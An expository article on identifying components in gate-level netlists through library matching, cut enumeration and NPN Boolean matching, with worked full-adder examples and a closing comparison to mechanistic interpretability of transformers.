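# Matching netlist subcircuits against libraries of known components, and whether the method carries over to neural networks

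## Netlists, component libraries and the matching problem

Library matching is a way to work out what an undocumented digital circuit does. An analyst starts with the circuit's gates and wires, cuts out small pieces of logic, and checks whether each piece computes the same thing as a library component, such as an adder or a counter. The method grew out of chip design, and people who inspect chips for security or legal reasons now use it. Researchers who study neural networks have what looks like much the same problem, because they can read every number inside a trained network and still not know which parts do what.

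### What synthesis removes

A logic gate takes one or more bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, a two-input XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and a NAND gate outputs the opposite of AND. Gates have no memory, so most chips also need storage elements, chiefly flip-flops, each of which holds one bit and loads a new one when a clock ticks. A gate-level netlist is a list of the gates and storage elements in a circuit and the wires between them. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that the field usually calls such a list a "sea of gates".

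Designers rarely write netlists themselves. They write in a hardware description language, where a single line can add two 32-bit numbers, and group those lines into named modules that can contain other modules. Synthesis automatically translates that description into gates. Its last stage, technology mapping, chooses cells (small ready-made gate layouts) from a manufacturer's set. The resulting netlist computes what the designer asked for, but *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one simple arithmetic expression may be spread over many Boolean operations.

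Synthesis tools often dissolve module boundaries so that they can optimise across them, and the silicon carries none of the names in the design files. An analyst who rebuilds the netlist from microscope images of a chip therefore has no names, comments, module boundaries or hierarchy. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) identifies these gaps as the practical difficulties. The order of the bits within a number is also usually lost, according to *HAL* (2025), a paper on an open-source netlist analysis tool of the same name. The analyst may know that 32 flip-flops belong together but not which one holds the lowest bit.

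### The components in the library

A component library is the set of reference functions or modules that an analyst compares unknown logic against. The important property of each entry is the function it computes.

A full adder takes three bits and counts how many are 1. It outputs the count as two bits: the sum, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the carry, which is 1 when at least two are. A chain of full adders, each passing its carry to the next, adds numbers of any width. A 2:1 multiplexer has two data inputs, *a* and *b*, and a select input, *s*. It outputs *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. An equality comparator outputs 1 when two numbers match in every bit, and a less-than comparator outputs 1 when the first number is smaller than the second.

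A counter needs storage because it holds a number and adds one to it at each clock tick. A four-bit counter runs from 0 to 15 and then starts again at 0. Each bit flips exactly when all the bits below it are 1.

A multiplier consists mostly of adders. It uses AND gates to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, then adds the results in columns, as in long multiplication. The benchmark page *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier* describes a well-known circuit whose 2,406 gates form a 15 by 16 grid of 240 adder cells. The cells are a mix of full adders, which add three bits, and half adders, which add two.

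One component can also do the job of another. The circuit in *c2670 Benchmark Circuit* uses an adder to test whether *Y* is greater than *X*, where both are 12-bit numbers. It inverts every bit of *X*, adds *Y*, and takes the carry out of the top bit as the result. In a four-bit version, inverting *X* gives 15 − *X*, so the sum is 15 + *Y* − *X*, which exceeds 15 and produces a carry exactly when *Y* is greater than *X*. For example, *X* = 5 and *Y* = 9 give a sum of 19 and a carry of 1, while *X* = *Y* = 5 gives a sum of 15 and a carry of 0. An analyst who finds the adder still has to notice the inverted input and trace the carry to recognize the circuit as a comparator.

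### Two adders with one truth table

The two ways to recognise a component are structural matching, which looks for the pattern in which its gates connect, and functional matching, which looks for the function it computes, however the gates connect.

Eckmann and Chisholm (1997), in *Assigning Functional Meaning to Digital Circuits*, a report from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, build one entirely from NAND gates. With inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* is the carry from the previous column, the circuit has nine gates:

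```
g1 = NAND(a, b)      g4 = NAND(g2, g3)    g7 = NAND(g5, c)
g2 = NAND(a, g1)     g5 = NAND(g4, c)     g8 = NAND(g6, g7)   sum
g3 = NAND(g1, b)     g6 = NAND(g4, g5)    g9 = NAND(g1, g5)   carry
```

The same adder needs only seven gates if XOR and AND are available:

```
x1 = XOR(a, b)       x3 = AND(a, b)       x6 = XOR(x3, x4)
x2 = XOR(x1, c) sum  x4 = AND(a, c)       x7 = XOR(x6, x5)    carry
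                     x5 = AND(b, c)
```

The circuits have no gate type in common, and the signals that feed their carries differ, but the outputs agree in all eight cases.

| a b c | NAND circuit: g1, g5 | XOR/AND circuit: x3, x4, x5 | sum | carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
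| 1 0 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard tool for structural matching is subgraph isomorphism, which treats the netlist as a graph and searches it for a copy of a smaller graph, the library pattern. Eckmann and Chisholm's toolset included an implementation of SubGemini, a 1993 algorithm of this kind. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) notes that in practice circuits have enough structure for efficient searches.

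The variety of possible wirings is a bigger problem than speed. A search for the nine-gate pattern will never find the seven-gate adder, so the library would need a separate entry for every wiring that a designer or a synthesis tool might produce. Eckmann and Chisholm concluded that no library could hold them all, particularly since some designers obscure their circuits on purpose. Synthesis adds to the variety even when nobody intends it. According to *Mixed Structural Choice Operator* (2025), a paper on technology mapping, two logic networks with the same function but different structure may give significantly different results after mapping. The circuits c499 and c1355, from a 1985 benchmark set, compute the same function, but c1355 has four NAND gates wherever c499 has an XOR gate, which raises the gate count from 202 to 546.

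Functional matching avoids this by comparing functions. One way is to rewrite both circuits as formulas in a canonical form, which is a form that comes out identical for any two circuits with the same function. Eckmann and Chisholm used formulas built only from XOR (written ⊕) and AND (written as a product). In that notation NAND(*x*, *y*) is *xy* ⊕ 1, and anything XORed with itself vanishes. Gate g4 works out to *a* ⊕ *b*, so the carry of the NAND adder becomes:

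carry = (*ab* ⊕ 1)((*a* ⊕ *b*)*c* ⊕ 1) ⊕ 1
= *ab*(*a* ⊕ *b*)*c* ⊕ *ab* ⊕ (*a* ⊕ *b*)*c*
= *ab* ⊕ *ac* ⊕ *bc*

The first term of the second line equals *abc* ⊕ *abc*, which is 0, so it drops out. The rest is the formula that the seven-gate circuit computes, so the match holds for every input.

But functional matching needs more preparation. The wires of an unknown circuit are unlabeled, so the test has to tolerate inputs in a different order, and often inverted signals. Two functions that agree after such changes are called NPN-equivalent. Functional matching also needs candidate subcircuits to test. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013) call the absence of any information about module boundaries the key challenge. They find candidates by listing each gate's cuts, which are small sets of signals that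 together determine the gate's value.

### From choosing cells to identifying components

The cuts and the matching both come from technology mapping, not reverse engineering. In technology mapping, a synthesis tool has to find a cell that can implement a given piece of logic. Benini and De Micheli's *A Survey of Boolean Matching Techniques for Library Binding* describes this step as a fundamental problem in binding a logic network to cells. Boolean matching solves it by deciding whether two Boolean functions are the same up to allowed changes such as reordering the inputs.

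During synthesis, the tool also has to cover the whole circuit with cells at the lowest total cost it can. *In Medio Stat Virtus* (Radi, Tempia Calvino and De Micheli, 2024) uses an example in which an AND cell costs 4, an XOR cell 12 and an inverter 1. Finding the lowest-cost cover is intractable, so real mappers produce covers that are good but not necessarily optimal.

The analyst works in the opposite direction, from existing cells to the larger component they might form. Azriel and colleagues call this a generalised technology mapping task and point out the difference in scale. A manufacturer's cell has a few inputs and one or two outputs, whereas a component in a chip may have tens or hundreds of connections. Trying every ordering of the inputs is therefore practical for cells but impractical for components of that size.

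People did this work by hand before they automated it. Mark Hansen, Hakan Yalcin and John Hayes at the University of Michigan recovered the high-level designs of the ISCAS-85 benchmarks, ten circuits of 160 to 3,512 gates that researchers had long used to test their tools. They described the work in *Unveiling the ISCAS-85 Benchmarks* (1999) and published the recovered models as *ISCAS High-Level Models*, which divides each circuit into standard blocks and gives the function of each block. Azriel and colleagues report that the three looked for standard components from manufacturers' databooks, searched for further copies of each block they identified, traced shared control signals and buses outward from the blocks they knew, and took hints from the wire names, which the benchmark files happened to preserve.

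Several of these techniques would fail on a modern chip. Looking for databook components suited circuits from 1985 but, as Azriel and colleagues observe, does not carry over to automatically synthesised circuits. Nor can an analyst count on having wire names. The search for repeated blocks has held up better. Subramanyan and colleagues present their cut-based matching as a generalisation of it that looks for repeated functions instead of repeated wiring.

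*A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Daudt Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes how later work moved steadily from manual evaluation towards automation using graph theory and machine learning. *HAL* includes a plugin that identifies additions, subtractions, multiplications by a constant and counters. In November 2026 Tang and colleagues reported a system in which a large language model directs a set of analysis tools and a separate checker verifies the answer. It recovered an exactly equivalent high-level description for all 30 circuits in a 2022 contest set. Those circuits are purely combinational (they contain gates but no storage elements), so the result does not cover counters or control logic.

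Most people who use these methods have a chip or chip design that they did not make and cannot fully trust. The best-known worry is the hardware trojan, which is malicious logic added to a chip. Subramanyan and colleagues expect a trojan that waits for a rare sequence of inputs to appear as a group of counters, decoders and multiplexers, so marking those components in the netlist would make the analyst's search much shorter. Their software does not detect trojans itself, and the analyst must still decide whether a circuit is malicious. Buyers of third-party designs want to check what they bought, and engineers with legacy hardware may need to repair or adapt a circuit whose documentation is lost. Companies look for their own blocks in competitors' chips as evidence of infringement. Fyrbiak and colleagues stress that people can use the same skills to copy a design or plant a trojan in it.

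Recovering a netlist from images of a chip is expensive. Karadağ and colleagues mention multi-million-dollar equipment for preparing and imaging samples, and they find that the method is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance. They also complain that almost all the published algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which imaging seldom produces.

### Transformers and network circuits

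A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Attention heads supply part of what is added. At each position, a head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The rest comes from blocks that process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the numbers that determine what each head and block does, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the predictions, so no designer chooses what any part does.

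Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a trained neural network have learned to do. As with a netlist, they have the complete wiring but no labels. Their unit of explanation is the network circuit, a set of parts and their connections that is said to carry out one identifiable computation. One much-studied part of such circuits is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

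Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, discussed the comparison with Itay Yona, a specialist in software and hardware reverse engineering, and published notes from their call as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona described looking for motifs, patterns that rarely occur outside one kind of task. If a large block of a program multiplies floating-point numbers, and the code that handles incoming images calls it, the block is very likely decompressing those images. Based on this, Nanda proposed training a small model on the behaviour of interest, studying how it does the job, extracting the characteristic patterns, and then scanning a real network for them.

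That is close to library matching, but with a weaker test. Nanda treats a match in the real network as non-rigorous evidence of what the network is doing, while the algebra above proves what the nine NAND gates compute on every input. Yona's aims were also narrower. On this account, experts seldom try to recover a whole program. They look for the part they care about and make educated guesses about the rest, whereas Subramanyan and colleagues try to identify as many components as they can.

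The notes also record what Nanda calls a big disanalogy. Software represents its inputs in standard ways that an expert already knows, whereas finding the representations in a neural network takes a lot of effort. Hardware is easier still, because every wire carries a 0 or a 1. Nanda wrote "I have no idea if it is analogous" about whether the experts' top-down habits would transfer to networks.

A chip library is useful because the same components recur across designs, and because a candidate subcircuit either computes the listed function or does not. Neither condition is guaranteed in a transformer, whose parts are learned in training and compute with continuous numbers. It is an open question whether separately trained networks share a component vocabulary, meaning a set of components that recur in recognisable form, and whether that vocabulary is stable enough for a description written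 for one network to identify the same component in another.

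## Listing candidate subcircuits by cut enumeration

A netlist without module boundaries doesn't show where an adder starts or stops. Cut enumeration treats each gate's output as the output of a possible component and lists all the small sets of signals that could be that component's inputs. Most of the resulting pieces of logic don't match any component the designer intended. The method works if the real components are in the list and the list is short enough to test.

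### Cuts and the recursion that lists them

A cut of a gate is a set of signals whose values determine the gate's output. Programs usually check this by following wires. According to *Cut enumeration*, a documentation page for the open-source logic library mockturtle, every path from the circuit's inputs to the gate must pass through at least one signal in the set. Flip-flop outputs count as circuit inputs because the bit a flip-flop holds depends on earlier clock ticks. The gate and everything between it and the cut form a subcircuit with one output, and the signals in the cut are its inputs.

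A cut is *k*-feasible if it has at most *k* signals. Every gate also has a trivial cut, which contains only the gate's own output. This cut describes no logic, but it lets the gate serve as an input to a larger subcircuit.

The program works from the circuit's inputs towards its outputs. Chatterjee, Mishchenko and Brayton, in *Factor Cuts*, a 2006 conference paper, give the rule for a gate *n* with inputs *x* and *y*, where Φ(*n*) is the set of cuts of *n*:

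```
Φ(n) = { {n} }                                                if n is a circuit input
Φ(n) = { {n} } ∪ { u ∪ v : u in Φ(x), v in Φ(y), |u ∪ v| ≤ k }   otherwise
```

The program joins each cut of one input with each cut of the other, keeps the unions that have at most *k* signals, and adds the trivial cut. Discarding the larger unions early is safe. In any *k*-feasible cut of *n* other than the trivial one, the part behind *x* is a cut of *x*, and the part behind *y* is a cut of *y*. Neither part has more than *k* signals, so the program has already listed both and will join them.

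The rule also produces cuts that contain unnecessary signals. If {*a*, *b*} fixes the gate's value, then *d* is unnecessary in {*a*, *b*, *d*}. The smaller cut dominates the larger one, which programs normally delete. These redundant cuts appear wherever a signal splits and reaches the same gate by two routes, as often happens in arithmetic circuits.

Deleting dominated cuts can remove useful matches. Kulkarni and Vrudhula (2016), in *Efficient Enumeration of Unidirectional Cuts for Technology Mapping of Boolean Networks*, give a small circuit in which a signal *x* is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* are both 0. The output is 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, or *x* is 1, or *d* is 1. With the cut {*a*, *b*, *x*, *d*}, this is a threshold function, which is 1 exactly when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value. But {*a*, *b*, *d*} dominates that cut, and its function is neither a threshold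 function nor one that a typical cell library would contain. An analyst looking for multiplexers could miss one for the same reason. If the select signal is computed from the two data bits, those two bits alone form a cut, and the three-signal cut that shows the multiplexer is deleted.

### The nine-NAND adder, worked by hand

Eckmann and Chisholm's full adder has nine NAND gates, g1 to g9, few enough that its cuts can be listed on paper. Gate g8 outputs the sum and g9 the carry. Let *k* be 3.

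The inputs have only their trivial cuts, so g1 gets {g1} and {*a*, *b*}. Gate g2 reads *a* and g1. Joining {*a*} with each cut of g1 gives {*a*, g1} and {*a*, *b*}, and the trivial cut {g2} makes three. Gate g3 is the mirror image, with *b* in place of *a*. At g4, which reads g2 and g3, the program has three cuts from each side and makes nine unions:

| | {g3} | {b, g1} | {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
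| **{g2}** | {g2, g3} | {b, g1, g2} | {a, b, g2} |
| **{a, g1}** | {a, g1, g3} | {a, b, g1} | {a, b, g1} |
| **{a, b}** | {a, b, g3} | {a, b, g1} | {a, b} |

All nine are small enough, but {*a*, *b*} dominates every other union that contains both *a* and *b*. Four cuts survive, plus {g4}. Carrying on in the same way gives the full list, in which the second cut in each row is simply the gate's own two inputs:

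| Gate | Cuts with at most three signals |
|---|---|
| g1 | {g1}, {a, b} |
| g2 | {g2}, {a, g1}, {a, b} |
| g3 | {g3}, {b, g1}, {a, b} |
| g4 | {g4}, {g2, g3}, {b, g1, g2}, {a, g1, g3}, {a, b} |
| g5 | {g5}, {c, g4}, {c, g2, g3}, {a, b, c} |
| g6 | {g6}, {g4, g5}, {c, g4}, {g2, g3, g5}, {c, g2, g3}, {a, b, g5}, {a, b, c} |
| g7 | {g7}, {c, g5}, {c, g4}, {c, g2, g3}, {a, b, c} |
| g8 (sum) | {g8}, {g6, g7}, {c, g5, g6}, {g4, g5, g7}, {c, g4}, {c, g2, g3}, {a, b, c} |
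| g9 (carry) | {g9}, {g1, g5}, {c, g1, g4}, {a, b, g5}, {a, b, c} |

At the sum gate, for example, the two filters remove most of the candidate cuts. Combining the seven cuts of g6 with the five cuts of g7 gives 35 unions. Only 11 of these have three signals or fewer, and removing duplicates and dominated cuts leaves six, plus the trivial cut.

The relevant cut, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, appears at both outputs. It appears at g8 because it is a cut of both g6 and g7. It appears at g9 because {*a*, *b*} is a cut of g1, {*a*, *b*, *c*} is a cut of g5, and their union still has only three signals.

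The program then needs the function that each gate computes from the cut. It writes each input as a string of eight bits, one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c* from 000 to 111, and applies the gates to whole strings:

```
a  = 00001111      g1 = 11111100      g6 = 11010111
b  = 00110011      g2 = 11110011      g7 = 10111110
c  = 01010101      g3 = 11001111      g8 = 01101001
                   g4 = 00111100      g9 = 00010111
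                   g5 = 11101011
```

The string for g8 is the parity function, which gives the sum of a full adder, and the string for g9 is the majority function, which gives the carry. The seven-gate adder built from XOR and AND gates also has the cut {*a*, *b*, *c*} at both outputs, so the program would find it the same way.

The nine gates have 41 cuts between them, and the adder accounts for two. A few others also match useful functions, such as XOR, which g4 computes from {*a*, *b*} and g8 computes from {*c*, g4}. Nothing in the list marks {*a*, *b*, *c*} as the boundary the designer drew. To find it, the analyst has to group the functions that differ only in input order, then compare them with a library.

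### How large to make *k*

Subramanyan and colleagues set *k* to 6. They found between 15 and 35 cuts per gate on average, and significantly more with a larger *k*. Six inputs are enough for most of the bitslices they wanted to find, which are small one-output functions that a designer repeats once per bit to build a wide component. A full adder and a 2:1 multiplexer, for example, each need three inputs. Six is also convenient because the truth table of a six-input function has 2⁶ = 64 entries and fits in one 64-bit word. Each extra input doubles the size of the table.

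The number of cuts is the bigger problem. A circuit with *n* signals has on the order of *n*^*k* possible sets of *k* signals. Most of these sets are not cuts, but the number of cuts still grows quickly. The sum gate above has 7 cuts at *k* = 3 and 11 at *k* = 4. The count stops at 13 because no gates feed *a*, *b* and *c*. In a chip, these signals would normally be the outputs of other gates with cuts of their own.

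Chatterjee and colleagues measured how the number of cuts grows with *k* on 16 benchmark circuits, which they first rewrote as two-input AND gates with inverters on the wires. At *k* = 6, the circuits averaged between about 25 and 118 cuts per gate. The highest average was for C6288, a 16-bit multiplier made of 240 adder cells. It had 279,197 cuts, which took 0.8 seconds to list. At *k* = 9, the program listed more than 3.2 million cuts for the multiplier in 126 seconds. The full number is higher, because the program stopped at 2,000 cuts per gate and 44% of the gates reached that limit. About 60% of the multiplier's gates feed more than one other gate, a much larger share than in most of the other circuits. The large number of cuts is awkward for reverse engineering because multipliers are among the components an analyst most wants to find.

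A comment in synthesis code hosted by foss-fpga-tools places the slowdown at a slightly smaller *k*, describing the procedure as fast at *k* = 5 but dramatically slower at *k* = 6 on some dense networks. The comment is informal, but it agrees with the figures for the multiplier.

Synthesis tools can skip some cuts because many different choices of cells give a good result. mockturtle lets the user cap both the size of a cut and the number kept at each gate, and it gives priority to cuts with fewer signals. The example in its documentation keeps eight cuts of up to six signals. Chatterjee and colleagues instead store a smaller set of cuts from which a program can build others when it needs them. At *k* = 9, the faster of their two schemes stored about 15% as many cuts as full enumeration and took less than a tenth of the time on average, though it still took 70 seconds on the multiplier. That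 scheme doesn't guarantee that every cut can be rebuilt. Skipping cuts is riskier for an analyst, because the program may skip the one cut that shows an adder.

Cleaning up the netlist first is a safer way to reduce the work. Subramanyan and colleagues analysed a large system-on-chip whose netlist contained many buffers, delay elements and pairs of inverters that cancel out. Each of these adds another signal with the same value as an existing one, so the same component kept appearing with slightly different boundaries. Removing these redundant elements cut the number of combinational elements from 375,090 to 168,730 without changing what the chip computes.

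### Components that no cut fits

Some components have too many inputs to fit in a six-input cut. A 4:1 multiplexer just fits, with four data inputs and two select inputs. An 8:1 multiplexer has eleven inputs, and a comparator that tests two 8-bit numbers for equality has sixteen. Six-input cuts can't capture either of these whole, but they can still find smaller pieces of them if the circuit contains such pieces.

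Subramanyan and colleagues find wide components by using multi-bit words as boundaries. Once their tool has grouped signals into words, it takes two words as inputs and a third as the output, and extracts all the logic in between. This let them recover the 8-bit arithmetic unit of an 8051 microcontroller, which they could not have found bit by bit. The unit adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on its control signals. However, the tool gets its first words from bitslices it has already matched, so the approach still depends on matching small cuts nearby.

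Cuts are also limited to logic with one output, because each cut belongs to one gate, but a full adder has two outputs. The usual remedy is to find the outputs separately and then pair them. In *BoolE*, Yin, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a full adder as a parity gate and a majority gate with identical inputs, which is what the worked example produced. Pairing is easy for a component with two outputs and three inputs, but harder when there are many outputs and each depends on a different set of inputs.

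The most serious failure happens when a signal on the boundary no longer exists. Suppose the sum from g8 feeds a second full adder, along with two new bits *d* and *e*. The second adder's cut should be {g8, *d*, *e*}. But during technology mapping, a synthesis tool may merge g8 into the gates it feeds, replacing them with larger cells that take g6 and g7 directly. The circuit still works, but no wire carries the first sum. A program could instead use the cut {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*}, which is small enough at *k* = 6, and it would find the parity of all five bits at the second sum output. At the second carry output, it would find the majority of *d*, *e* and the parity of *a*, *b* and *c*. Neither is the function of a full adder, and raising *k* does not help because the missing wire can't be in any cut.

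Yin and colleagues show this in a 3-bit multiplier that contained three full adders before technology mapping. After mapping to a 7-nanometre cell library, cut enumeration in ABC, a widely used academic synthesis tool, found only one. They recover some of the lost boundaries by rewriting the netlist into equivalent forms.

### Enumerating whole subcircuits directly

A program could list every connected group of gates, with any number of outputs, rather than building up from one-output pieces. White (2000) tried this in *Candidate Subcircuit Enumeration for Module Identification in Digital Circuits*, a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University that grew out of Chisholm's project at Argonne.

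The number of candidate subcircuits grows discouragingly fast. In a circuit shaped like a full binary tree with *n* levels, let *x*ₙ be the number of ways to choose either a connected group that includes the top gate or nothing at all. Then *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ² + 1, because each of the two branches below the top gate can contribute any of its own groups or none, and the added 1 counts the choice of nothing. The count is therefore roughly squared with each level, going from 2 for a single gate to 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for a tree of five levels and 31 gates.

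White reduced this in several ways. The program numbers the gates and adds them to a group only in an order the numbers allow, so it never builds the same group twice. It also requires a group to contain either all of a gate's inputs or none of them, because a gate with one input missing has no definite function. A stricter version applies the same rule to the gates that each gate feeds, which keeps only self-contained groups.

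| Circuit | Gates | Connected groups | With complete inputs | Self-contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit adder | 8 | 114 | 18 | 6 |
| 2-bit adder | 15 | 3,408 | 114 | 24 |
| 3-bit adder | 22 | 98,922 | 522 | 66 |
| Benchmark x2 | 54 | not finished | 104,178,928 | 98,322 |

The self-contained groups in x2 took about 4 seconds to list, while the groups with complete inputs took more than an hour. But listing only self-contained groups can miss components, because optimisation often makes two components share a gate, and then neither is self-contained.

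White concluded that the circuit has to be kept below about 100 gates, which means dividing a real chip into parts first, and recommended capping the size of each group. The number of groups rises steeply with the cap. An arithmetic unit of 79 gates yielded 4,722 groups when each could have up to 10 gates, and more than 12 million when each could have up to 20. Cut enumeration suits arithmetic better because it limits the number of signals crossing the boundary rather than the number of gates inside. The cut {*a*, *b*, *c*} encloses eight gates at the sum output, and the same three signals would be enough to describe it if it enclosed eighty.

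*Digital Circuit Reverse Engineering Using Macro block mapping Methods* (Chang, 2020), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, combines the two ideas. Its program lists 6-feasible cuts and looks for one whose function matches one output of a library component. It then searches nearby gates for the component's other outputs and joins the pieces into one subcircuit.

Chang gives two rules to prevent errors when joining pieces. The first is that every output must feed at least one gate outside the subcircuit. An XOR gate built from smaller gates may compute the AND of its inputs internally, and without this rule a program would report a half adder with that AND as its carry. The second rule is that internal gates may feed only other gates in the same subcircuit. Otherwise, the subcircuit would have an output that the library component lacks.

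The nine-NAND adder passes both tests as long as the rest of the circuit uses its sum and carry, since the other seven gates feed only each other and those two outputs. The sum alone fails because g1 and g5 also feed the carry. The XOR at g4 also fails, because g1 feeds g9 too. The tests prevent false reports, but they also reject pieces that compute a library function. A method that matches one output at a time would accept those pieces.

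Chang's program handled circuits of a few hundred cells. It processed one benchmark of 657 cells in 11 seconds and found 105 components. On another, with 508 cells, it took 124 seconds to find one. It had not finished a circuit of 1,132 cells after 20 minutes, and Chang concluded that the method does not scale to circuits with thousands of cells. The times are uneven because the program replaces each component it recognises with a single block, which shrinks the circuit. When the library matches little, the circuit stays large, a gate can have more than 500 cuts, and the program keeps calling a slow matching routine that usually finds no match.

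Listing the cuts is probably not what stopped it. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, an earlier conference version of the work by Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, reports a full analysis of a 14,291-gate floating-point design in under nine minutes with the same limit of six signals. They match one-output functions first, then use the wiring to group the outputs, when far fewer candidates are left.

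## Testing whether a candidate computes a library function

Cut enumeration gives the analyst a truth table for every cut, and Boolean matching compares each table with those of the library functions. The analyst has to choose which differences in input order and inversion to ignore. An analyst who ignores too few will miss components, and one who ignores too many may label a subtractor as an adder.

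### Which differences to ignore

A candidate can match a library function even if their truth tables differ in some rows, because the input wires of an unknown circuit come in no particular order. Subramanyan and colleagues give the example of *ab* + *c* and *bc* + *a* (where + means OR), which differ only in the names of the inputs. Two functions are P-equivalent if reordering the inputs turns one into the other. NP-equivalence also allows inverting any of the inputs, and NPN-equivalence allows inverting the output as well.

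With *n* inputs, there are *n*! ways to order them, 2ⁿ ways to choose which to invert, and two choices for the output (inverted or not). That makes *n*! × 2ⁿ⁺¹ transformations, which is 6 × 16 = 96 for three inputs and 720 × 128 = 92,160 for six.

A test that allows more transformations can tell apart fewer classes of functions. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the number of classes under P-equivalence (*A003180*), NP-equivalence (*A000616*) and NPN-equivalence (Sloane, *Number of NPN-equivalence classes of Boolean functions of n or fewer variables*).

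| Inputs | Functions | P classes | NP classes | NPN classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 80 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,984 | 402 | 222 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 37,333,248 | 1,228,158 | 616,126 |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |

Real circuits use very few of the 2.0 × 10¹⁴ NPN classes, which are too many for any library to hold. *Fast Exact NPN Classification with Influence-aided Canonical Form* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) took 1,054,270 six-input functions from the cuts of the standard EPFL benchmark suite and found only 2,339 NPN classes among them. A library of those classes would cover all of those cuts, although many of its entries would probably be fragments that designers have no name for.

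### Matching a majority function with one input inverted

Suppose a cut has the signals *a*, *b* and *c*, and its function is the majority of (NOT *a*), *b* and *c*. Its truth table is 01110001, with one bit for each input combination from 000 to 111, as in the nine-NAND example. The library's entry for a full adder's carry is the plain majority function, 00010111, which differs from the cut's truth table in four places.

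One way to compare them is by canonical form, which here means a single representative function for each class. A common choice is the function whose truth table, read as a binary number, is the smallest in the class. The slow way to find it is to apply all 96 transformations to 01110001. They produce only eight different strings, each of them 12 times:

| Inputs inverted in the majority function | Truth table | As a number |
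|---|---|---|
| none | 00010111 | 23 |
| c | 00101011 | 43 |
| b | 01001101 | 77 |
| a | 01110001 | 113 |
| b, c | 10001110 | 142 |
| a, c | 10110010 | 178 |
| a, b | 11010100 | 212 |
| a, b, c | 11101000 | 232 |

Reordering or inverting the inputs of a three-input majority function, or inverting its output, produces only a few distinct truth tables. Reordering the inputs only moves the inversions around, and inverting the output has the same effect as inverting all three inputs. Read as binary numbers, the smallest of these truth tables is 23, which is the plain majority function, so the cut matches the library entry. A program needs to find this number only once per cut. It can then look the number up in an index, so adding entries to the library hardly slows it down.

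Signatures make the work much shorter. A signature is a number, or a list of numbers, that stays the same under the allowed transformations or changes in a predictable way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking NPN Classification from Face and Point Characteristics of Boolean Functions*, use several, including these three:

- The satisfy count is the number of rows in which the output is 1.
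- The cofactor counts are the satisfy counts that remain after fixing one input at 0 or at 1.
- The influence of an input is the number of pairs of rows that differ only in that input and have different outputs.

For 01110001, the satisfy count is 4. Three of the four rows with *a* = 0 have output 1, but only one of the rows with *a* = 1 does. For *b* and *c* it is the other way round, with one at 0 and three at 1. Flipping any one input changes the output in two of the four possible pairs. Sorting the numbers removes the effect of input order:

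| Function | Satisfy count | Cofactor counts, sorted | Influences, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Majority with *a* inverted | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2:1 multiplexer | 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Parity | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |

The satisfy count can't separate any of these functions. Influence separates parity from the rest, and the cofactor counts separate the multiplexer from the majority function.

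The cofactor counts also show which inputs to invert. In *A Canonical-based NPN Boolean Matching Algorithm Utilizing Boolean Difference and Cofactor Signature*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2017) invert an input if fixing it at 0 leaves more 1s than fixing it at 1. Here the rule inverts only *a*, which gives 00010111. The three inputs are now interchangeable, so the program doesn't need to try different orders. Because the truth table has as many 0s as 1s, the program also has to try the inverted output, 10001110. The rule then inverts *b* and *c*, which gives 00010111 again. In total, the program checks two candidates instead of 96.

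### Telling an adder from a subtractor

The function in this example is also the borrow output of a full subtractor. A full subtractor computes *a* − *b* − *c* for one column of a subtraction, where *c* is the borrow from the previous column. It borrows when *b* + *c* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 0, that happens when at least one of *b* and *c* is 1, and if *a* is 1, it happens only when both are. This gives the truth table 01110001. The subtractor's other output, the difference, is the parity of the three bits, the same function as an adder's sum.

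A full adder and a full subtractor each compute a parity function and a member of the majority class, so an NPN test that checks each output separately can't distinguish them. An analyst who relied on this test could recover a processor's arithmetic unit without knowing whether it adds or subtracts.

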